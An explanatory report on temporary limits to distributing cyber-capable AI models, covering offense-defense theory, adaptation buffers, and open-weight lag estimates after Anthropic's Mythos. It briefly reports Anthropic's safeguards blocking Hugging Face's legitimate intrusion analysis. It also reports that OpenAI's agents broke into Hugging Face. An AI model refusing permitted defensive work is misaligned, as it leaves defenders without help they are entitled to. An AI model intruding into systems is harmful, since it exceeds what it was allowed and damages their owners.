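# Temporary limits on AI distribution: attacker advantage, expiry dates and defensive milestones

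## What does it mean to limit AI distribution until defenses catch up?

A distribution limit is a government rule or developer's decision that restricts who may use or download an AI model because the model could help people cause serious harm. Some people who accept such limits want them to be temporary. They reason that a new capability may help attackers do more harm than it helps defenders prevent, but only until defenders adapt. In their view, a limit serves a purpose during this period, the offense-dominance window, but afterwards keeps a useful tool from the public for little gain in safety.

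Most of the recent argument concerns computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit undiscovered flaws in software. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing at first gave the model only to a fixed set of critical infrastructure companies, so they could repair their own systems.

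A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do something its owner does not permit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. An exploit is the code or technique that uses a vulnerability to break into a system. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but only on machines whose operators install it.

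### The offense-defense balance

The claim that a capability "favors attackers" comes from the study of war. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) credits the theory to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who set it out in 1978. For Jervis, offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

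Jervis split the offense-defense balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attack. The answer affects arms races. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. That affects how easily a crisis becomes a war.

The question about money applies more easily to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. When the balance shifts toward defense, harms become less likely and less severe.

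Jervis argued that the balance between offense and defense depends on both technology and geography, and that it changes over time. Medieval fortresses favored the defender until artillery improved enough to break them. He also showed how badly people can misjudge the balance. Before 1914, European leaders expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage.

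*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that an AI system is not inherently offensive or defensive, and that the same system can favor attackers in one domain and defenders in another. For example, a model that finds flaws in source code probably helps the defender when a single company owns the code and can send a fix to every user overnight, but it probably helps the attacker when the flaw is in a water utility's control equipment that nobody has updated in ten years.

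Lohn doubts that anyone could usefully define a single offense-defense balance for cyber conflict. "Balance" can refer to expense, damage, coercive power or inconvenience, and estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. He would rather ask whether a given change favors attackers or defenders. "AI favors attackers" is too vague a finding to justify a temporary limit, and far too vague to justify ending one. The finding needs to specify a capability, the defenders it threatens and a date.

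### Forms of limit

The most basic limit is to withhold a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights can still offer the model online, monitor its users and cut off their access. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* therefore separates limits on weights from limits on online access, because many of the tools for correcting a mistake disappear once the weights are public.

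A staged release makes a model available gradually. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calls OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2, an early language model, the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI later released GPT-4 first to approved developers and then gradually to the wider public.

A developer can also release a model to everyone and block some of its functions. Anthropic did this on June 9, 2026 with Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. An older, weaker model answers requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs). Such safeguards are imperfect, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing them across a wide range of requests.

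Under trusted access, vetted users get capabilities that the developer blocks for the public. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber are two examples. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call both important but limited in scope. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that by June 2026 the leading developers were converging on this approach for their most cyber-capable models. Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry by Design*, had already proposed a graded version in which developers promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the riskiest by default, while prioritizing defenders at every level.

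Export licensing differs in that a government decides who can have access. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing Mythos or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

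Several of these forms of limit can apply at once. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic's two models came under four of them: closed weights, trusted access, blocked functions and licensing. Lifting one leaves the others in place, so a promise to end "the limit" means little unless it specifies which one.

### The argument in five premises

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner comes closest to a full statement of the view that limits should be temporary. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a novel pathogen, that some people will try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the usual conclusion that access should be denied indefinitely. Any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach, so a permanent ban would have to police ever more people, less and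 less effectively. She would use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen it.

Toner does not propose an expiry clause. Extended to a limit that ends, the argument runs:

1. A new capability favors attackers when it first appears.
2. That advantage is temporary, because defenses can catch up.
3. A distribution limit delays attackers and so buys time.
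4. Defenders use the time to protect what is at risk.
5. The limit then ends.

The first four premises justify a limit, and the fifth distinguishes this view from an argument for permanent control. Any one of the five can be false even if the others are true.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect AI to raise cybersecurity risks in the near term (Galvin, 2026, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*). One reason, according to Corsi and colleagues, is that exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. But the AI-assisted campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski review relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. AI seems to have helped those attackers more by increasing the number of attacks than by giving them new ways to break in. Anthropic's Mythos model may change this, since the company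 says a preview version found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser.

Even supporters of the second premise treat it as conditional. The National Academies think that AI can strengthen cybersecurity in the long run, given investment and coordination. The premise may be harder to support in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense already has the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A limit that makes sense for software flaws could therefore rest on a false premise if applied to pathogens.

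Whether limits give defenders more time depends on what other developers can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) accepts that restrictions delay specific attacks on specific products, but denies that they limit capability for long. It cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. On April 30, 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos, the institute reported that a second developer's model scored 71.4 percent on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, extends the doubt to models that anyone can download.

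The fourth premise may be the weakest. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) supports managed access but warns that defenders will waste their head start unless someone sorts the discovered flaws, develops usable fixes and distributes them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* finds that AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities but repairs lag behind.

Commey's model joins the third premise to the fourth. A period of defender-only access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if

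T_P < min(T_S, τ)

where T_P is the time defenders take to put protection in place, T_S is the time sophisticated attackers take to get an equivalent model elsewhere, and τ is the date of public release. Commey treats both waiting times as random, with a constant chance per unit of time: μ for defenders and λ for attackers. The probability of meeting the condition is then

[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

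Under Commey's baseline assumption, attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years. If defenders need six months on average, a six-month limit works about 52 percent of the time, a one-year limit works about 64 percent of the time, and no limit of any length works more than 68 percent of the time. If defenders need only three months, the six-month limit works 74 percent of the time. These inputs are assumed, not measured, but any values produce a ceiling that only faster defenders or slower attackers can raise.

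On the fifth premise, limits do sometimes end. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, 2026, after 18 days. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the decision followed regular talks between the company and the government. This is some evidence that officials will lift a restriction, but poor evidence that they will do so according to a set rule, because this one ended through negotiation. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that American restrictions of this sort often get half-reverted but that "something usually sticks."

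### The charge of concentrated power

The temporary view is partly an answer to an older complaint that limits on dangerous AI leave powerful systems with a few companies and governments. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Jeremy Howard, 2023) made an early and detailed case for that complaint. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a regulator who demands a guarantee must confine the public to a narrow, supervised service. People inside the companies would keep the full model and could use it to build the next one faster than outsiders can, which would widen the gap. He warned that these effects might be impossible to undo.

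People who hold this view can still take the dangers seriously. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that licenses for powerful models would gain a few years at most and increase concentration.

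The events of June 2026 extended the charge to the state. The Stimson Center notes that the export controls followed a public clash over military use of Anthropic's models, and worries that officials could use safety measures to punish a company that displeases them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that, for other countries, the same power means a producing state can withdraw access within days, regardless of alliances.

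The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it objects to the precedent and to restriction as a long-term answer. An expiry date addresses that objection by limiting how long only a few organizations have the capability. It also changes who must argue their case. A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless someone acts to renew it, so the people who want the limit must justify it again, whereas without an end date the people shut out must persuade someone to lift it.

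Howard's point about the head start still holds despite this reply, because a company that spends a year building a successor with a model nobody else could use keeps that successor after the year ends.

How the limit ends also matters. The simplest option is a fixed date, when the limit lapses whether or not defenders have finished. Commey's defender-first policy, for example, sets the time of public release in advance. A defensive milestone instead ends the limit when defenses reach a specified level, such as 90 percent of hospitals having installed a given set of patches. A milestone fits the reasoning behind the limit better than a date does, but someone has to measure progress, and the limit has no end if defenders stall.

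A promise to review is much weaker than either. It obliges officials or a company only to reconsider the restriction, which continues if they do nothing. Critics who fear permanent control have little reason to accept it. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to confine its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default," but under a promise to review it would become the default if nobody acted.

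## Why would attackers gain first, and why might the advantage end?

Suppose a new AI model can find a previously unknown flaw in a program by reading its code. An attacker and the company that makes the program run the model on the same morning and find the same flaw. The attacker can use the flaw once they have turned it into an exploit that works on a target. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counts exploit development as a separate skill from finding flaws. But it also judges that Mythos was a major advance in exploit development, so AI is shortening that step too.

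The company has much more to do than the attacker. Its engineers have to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, and test that it doesn't break anything customers depend on. Every customer then has to install the fix, and a hospital may wait weeks until it can safely switch off the affected machine. Releasing the fix can even help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* lists exploits for known but unpatched flaws among the dangers that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

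Attackers also have some lasting advantages. They need to succeed only once, as CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report on AI and cyber conflict, points out. Lohn collected nine arguments that offense has the advantage, including that attackers choose whom to strike and when, and that defenders have more bureaucracy. He also collected nine for defense, including that attackers have to get through every layer of protection, and that defenders can watch their own networks. But a temporary advantage must have a cause that goes away, and most of these arguments describe lasting conditions. Attackers could choose their targets long before AI, for example, and will still be able to when every defender has it.

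Attackers would most likely gain first because they adopt new tools sooner than defenders. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that corporate security has become slow, bureaucratic and focused more on compliance than on practical protection. He expects a period in which attackers successfully target organizations that lag behind, especially small and medium-sized firms.

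Limits on AI can make that lag worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own AI agents helped it detect the intrusion quickly, but when it tried to analyze the intrusion with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to Maschmeyer, Hugging Face had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

### What could reverse the advantage

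A program contains a finite number of flaws. Exploiting a flaw doesn't remove it, but when defenders fix one, it is gone for everyone who installs the fix. If defenders can find flaws easily enough, they can in principle leave few for attackers to exploit.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes this case from its work on the Firefox browser. Working with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model, Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in one Firefox release. An early version of Mythos then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150.

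Mozilla also explains why attackers used to have the advantage. Automated testing reached some parts of the code better than others, and finding the remaining bugs took scarce human experts. An attacker could spend months of expert labor on a single bug, but Mozilla couldn't afford to do that for every part of the browser. A model that finds whatever a human expert can find makes all these bugs cheap to find, so an attacker gains less by spending months on one.

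Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. The first claim is better supported than the second. Mozilla had seen no category of flaw that humans could find and Mythos couldn't. This is evidence that the model matches human experts, but not that it found everything. Given the jump from 22 to 271, the next model might even find more. Firefox is also a favorable case for defenders, since one organization controls the code and has a dedicated security team.

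Defenders usually know more about their own systems than attackers do. A company can give a model its source code, design documents and test results, while an outsider attacking closed software may have only the finished program. With open-source software, both sides can read the code, but the legal scholar Peter Swire argues that publication still helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers are prompted to fix the ones they learn about. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) contrasts this with Swire's example of an army, which would learn little from outsiders by publishing the location of its land mines.

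Flaws are easiest to remove before anyone uses the software. If a company uses a model to check each change before release, customers don't have to install patches for the flaws it finds, and attackers have no chance to exploit them first. Anthropic expects the capabilities that make its models dangerous to also help produce new software with far fewer security bugs. Mozilla is more cautious about AI-written code. It warns in a footnote that programs could become too complex for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them. New code also brings new flaws, so even if existing software has a finite number of them, the total will grow if programmers add flaws faster than defenders remove them.

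Maschmeyer gives another reason to expect defenders to benefit eventually. He argues that AI is good at recognizing patterns, which helps detect intruders, and bad at the deception that a quiet break-in requires. OpenAI's agents took 17,600 actions in four days at Hugging Face, which made them easy to notice. But one noisy intruder is weak evidence about quiet ones, and an attacker's AI may get better at deception. Maschmeyer himself says a golden age for defense "will not come by itself."

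### Why more effort can help attackers first

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They found that for software flaws, growing investment favors attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

In their model a system has N flaws. Attackers find *a* of them at random, and defenders independently find *d*. A flaw gives the attackers a zero-day only if the defenders missed it, and the chance that the defenders missed any particular flaw is (N − d)/N. As long as neither side has found everything, the attackers can therefore expect

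zero-days = a × (N − d)/N

Take an invented program with 100 flaws and two sides that are equally good at finding them.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attackers can expect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they discover. As both sides find more, the overlap grows. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the overlap grows faster than the attackers' discoveries, leaving them with fewer flaws to use.

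The formula also suggests what defender-only access can achieve. Suppose each side finds 10 flaws by hand, and a new model lets anyone who has it find 50. If both sides get the model at once, the attackers go from 9 zero-days to 25. If only the defenders get it, the attackers drop to 5. But when the limit ends and the attackers get the model too, they reach 25 anyway, unless the defenders have made further progress. If the defenders have used the time to find 90 flaws, the attackers get only 5. What matters is how much of the stock the defenders clear before the limit ends, and having the model first is worth little if they stop halfway. (Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, so a before-and-after comparison stretches it. They suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.)

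Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee the pattern:

1. Full defense of any one point stops an attack there.
2. With enough investment, defenders can fully defend every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, attackers can exploit a gap.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but achieves something if it gets through at one.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground war, because a front has a limited length and troops can eventually fill it. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but didn't extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian frontier, and the German army exploited the gap. Cost was a significant reason for the gap. They think it plausible that the defense would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

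Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose defenders fire one interceptor at each incoming missile, and one in ten misses. Then 10 missiles get through in an attack of 100, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Defenders can't solve this just by firing many more interceptors at each missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. If both sides invest more at the same ratio, the attacker keeps gaining, so a limit meant to last until defenders catch up would never expire. Biology may be another exception.

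CNAS gives a reason to doubt the second condition for software too. The most capable AI systems take a lot of computing power to run. If this continues, defenders may be unable to afford the best models across all their systems, while an attacker can pay to examine one promising part. Mozilla could afford to search Firefox thoroughly, but a county government with hundreds of old programs probably couldn't. CNAS adds that defenders need their AI to be reliable, whereas an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can tolerate more failures.

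The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody introduces new flaws. Relaxing the first assumption helps defenders, because if both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, and a flaw that both find is no longer a zero-day. But Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a RAND study, the most sophisticated at the time, which supported the claim that attackers rarely found the flaws that defenders found. They therefore call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. In the long run, they expect automation to favor defense if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

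### Toner's adaptation buffer

The theory so far gives a reason to let defenders go first, but Toner argues that they can't do so indefinitely. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whatever model is most advanced at the time. Such models keep getting more expensive to build, so a government can concentrate on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Once somebody has reached that level, it gets cheaper for everyone else to reach.

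Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

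Better chips give more computing power per dollar, and better algorithms need less computing power for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of these improvements. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model than before.

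Suppose a large developer is the first to build a model that can find serious software flaws. Because of the access effect, a smaller company can afford to train an equivalent a few years later, and eventually an individual can too. Meanwhile, the performance effect has given the large developer a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest using that lead for defense, by finding vulnerabilities with the stronger model before anyone can exploit them with a weaker one.

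This lead can shrink. Once a model does a job about as well as anyone needs, further improvements add little, and other developers catch up. Large developers may still have enough computing power to run many more copies, which would help with CNAS's worry about cost if they used that power to protect other people's systems. In some fields, even a much better model may not help the defender enough. Toner thinks using advanced models against weaker ones can work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of preparing.

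Much of the preparation she has in mind doesn't require AI. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as rough ideas because she isn't a specialist in the field.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new models private while open equivalents lag behind. The other is to forecast a capability earlier, so that defenders can start before it exists. AI companies already test how much their models help people make biological weapons, and Toner thinks the results gave enough warning to begin work on defenses against novices creating known pathogens. Forecasting has the advantage of not restricting anyone's access.

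### When is the buffer long enough?

A simple model puts these pieces together. Let B be the adaptation buffer, the time from the first demonstration of a capability until it is widely available. Let D be the defense lead time, which is how long defenders need to protect an agreed share of what is at risk. If defenders start work at the first demonstration, then

exposure = max(0, D − B)

This is Commey's race with fixed times instead of random ones. A distribution limit works by increasing B. The example below uses invented numbers to compare the same six-month limit in two cases.

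| Months | Browser | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer without a limit | 4 | 4 |
| Defense lead time | 9 | 48 |
| Exposure without a limit | 5 | 44 |
| Buffer with a six-month limit | 10 | 10 |
| Exposure with the limit | 0 | 38 |

The limit is long enough for the browser, with a month to spare. For the water utilities, it delays the start of the exposure from month 4 to month 10, but most of the harm would still occur. Covering the whole gap would take a 44-month limit, and by then the access effect may have made the capability so cheap that the limit no longer keeps it from anyone. The utilities would do better to shorten their defense lead time, D. Cutting a month from D reduces exposure as much as adding a month to the buffer, without withholding the model from anyone.

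Repair is becoming the constraint for defenders, as BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* also argues, so an estimate of D based only on how fast they find flaws can be too low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that several software makers have 1,200 flaws in their products. AI finds 200 a month, and their engineers can fix 120. After six months the AI has found every flaw, but 480 still need fixing, which takes another four months.

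A better model that finds 400 flaws a month would complete the search in three months, but it would leave a backlog of 840, and the engineers would still finish in month ten. If the limit ended when the search did, more unfixed flaws would be exposed with the better model than with the worse one. If new code also adds 30 flaws a month, the engineers reduce the total number of unfixed flaws by only 90 a month and need more than 13 months. If it adds 120, they never finish. These figures leave out the time customers take to install each fix.

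### Where the model can fail

The formula assumes that defenders use the time. If they do nothing during a limit of length L, they finish L months later, the attackers get the capability L months later, and the exposure is the same as before:

(D + L) − (B + L) = D − B

In that case the limit has only postponed the harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the related objection that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on companies investing in defense. If attackers invest and defenders don't, attackers have the advantage, even if growing investment by both sides would eventually favor defense. A limit may encourage delay, because a manager with a tight budget can reasonably put off an expensive upgrade while the dangerous model is out of attackers' reach.

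Some equipment will never get a patch. Its manufacturer may have gone out of business, or its owner may be unable to shut it down. If 15 percent of the machines at risk can't be patched, defenders might patch 80 percent of the total in a year but could never reach 90 percent, so whether D is finite depends on the agreed share. Owners can still disconnect the machines that can't be patched, replace them or protect them in other ways.

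Defenders can also slow an attacker down. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models a race between an attacker getting past a series of defenses and a defender detecting the attempt. In that model, small changes in the defender's relative speed can offset exponential changes in the number of attacks. Defenders can gain relative speed by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave a network, or locking accounts after failed logins. None of these measures requires a patch, but they also slow ordinary work.

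B is also uncertain. It varies by attacker, since a government might steal a model's weights long before criminals could download an equivalent. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until after they have released the model widely, which leaves no buffer. A limit on new models also can't help if, as Toner worries might happen, somebody discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

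Finally, the harm can last longer than the exposure, which measures only how long attackers have an opening. An attacker who gets into a network can steal passwords, copy its plans and leave a hidden way back in. Installing a patch closes the original hole but doesn't remove the intruder. In the invented case above, the water utilities finish their work in month 48 and then have to find out who got in during the previous 38 months.

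## How long can a limit keep a capability out of attackers' hands?

Anthropic can choose who uses Mythos, but it can't control when another company publishes an equally good model. Once an equivalent open-weight model exists, attackers can download it and ignore Anthropic's restrictions. A limit on one company's model therefore keeps a capability from attackers for about as long as open-weight developers need to catch up.

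In the invented example of the browser and the water utilities, a six-month limit lengthened the adaptation buffer by six months. A limit does that only if it binds everyone who could release an equivalent model, and the limit on Mythos bound only Anthropic. It kept attackers from getting the capability from Anthropic on the first day and made it harder for competitors to train on the model's outputs, but it didn't stop competitors from building equivalent models.

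### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open model as level if it beat the older leading model in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings. If the open model had to have a higher score outright, the lag would grow to six months.

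Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). But the uncertainty range around Kimi's score ran from 148 to 159, so it may have matched both models.

Epoch thinks the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their best models, and Anthropic was withholding Mythos during part of those months.

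An average over many skills is a poor guide to hacking ability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts these models four to seven months behind. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single flaw. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February.

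The higher figure comes from simulated networks. In one of them, a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and because a model may stall through lack of hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan. Poor planning probably matters less to expert attackers, who can plan the attack themselves and use the model for single steps. They may be only four months behind, while a novice who needs the model to run the whole attack has to wait longer.

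AISI made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so a determined attacker might find the gap slightly smaller. Attackers who wait also pay less. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

In June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon cited a lag of about eight months, based on past trends. That falls within the six to ten months that AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, instead compared models by how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that each model completes half the time. It put open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open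 models could handle tasks about half as long as closed models could.

These estimates differ on whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the gap on cyber tasks fell between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch's estimate for general capability rose from three months to four. AISI also warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

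All these lags are based on release dates, which don't show when a developer finished its model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. The American companies are therefore further ahead in the laboratory than the release dates suggest. Defenders outside the company, such as hospitals, don't benefit from that lead until they can use the model, so a developer that gave them access sooner after training would lengthen their head start without delaying anyone else's access.

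### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. During that time, it tested and strengthened its controls and gave access only to selected security partners.

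The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* confirms the two-week delay and an August launch, which puts the release at about August 28, 143 days (just under five months) after the Mythos announcement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's hold is an example of a limit with an end date, but it added only 14 days to a buffer that had already lasted 129.

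Whether the buffer ended on that date depends on how close GLM-5.3 is to Mythos. Anthropic's researchers think it is close. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) states that similarly capable models "have now arrived."

Their main evidence is ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent), a difference small enough to be chance. But the sample is smaller than it looks, because ExploitBench contains only 41 flaws. If Anthropic divided the attempts evenly, each model tried each flaw ten times, and GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws.

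In Anthropic's second test, a model had to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 managed this in 4 percent of 100 randomly selected tasks, and Mythos managed 6 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. If both models faced the same tasks, the difference is two successes, too few to show which model is better. The results show more clearly that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from two months earlier, which succeeded at none of the tasks. Opus 4.6 also succeeded at none.

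The change was abrupt for open-weight models as a group. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Kimi K3 scored zero on Anthropic's second test, and The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on exploits. A defender who looked only at Kimi K3 would have expected a longer wait, and an average lag doesn't show when the next jump will come.

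Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. Tom's Hardware points out that the company develops closed models, is considering a stock market listing and has called for regulation. A warning about a free competitor suits all three. But the company is conceding that customers can download something close to a model it wouldn't sell them. The test results deserve more weight than Anthropic's interpretation of them, but they are still worth checking against outside evidence.

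In its own assessment, published on September 17, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but about four months behind leading American systems. CAISI measured that lag against current American models, not Mythos Preview, so the figure doesn't confirm that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. The figure is compatible with Anthropic's result, since four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, three weeks after the Mythos announcement.

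Other evidence suggests a larger gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026, before Mythos. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

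These findings can all be true if GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos at writing exploits, which is closely related to a skill Z.ai had trained it for, but not at hacking in general. In that case, the buffer for exploit development lasted a little under five months, while the buffer for everything else Mythos could do was still running in October, more than six months after the announcement. A limit that ended when "an equivalent model" became available would have to specify which capabilities that model must match.

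Attackers also don't all benefit on the day a model is released. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards, but running the full model takes a lot of computing power. A criminal group can rent that power, while someone with a home computer has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. This wait may also get shorter. In one Anthropic test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an exploit from two known flaws with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in fees.

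### Are a few months enough?

Commey's model of the race between attackers and defenders gives a rough answer. Its ceiling on the defenders' chance of finishing first is

A / (A + D)

where A is the attackers' average wait and D is the defenders' average time. Commey assumed a wait of about 12.6 months. The measured lags suggest four to eight.

| Defenders' average time | Attackers wait 4 months | Attackers wait 8 months | Attackers wait 12.6 months |
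|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 73% | 81% |
| 6 months | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| 48 months | 8% | 14% | 21% |

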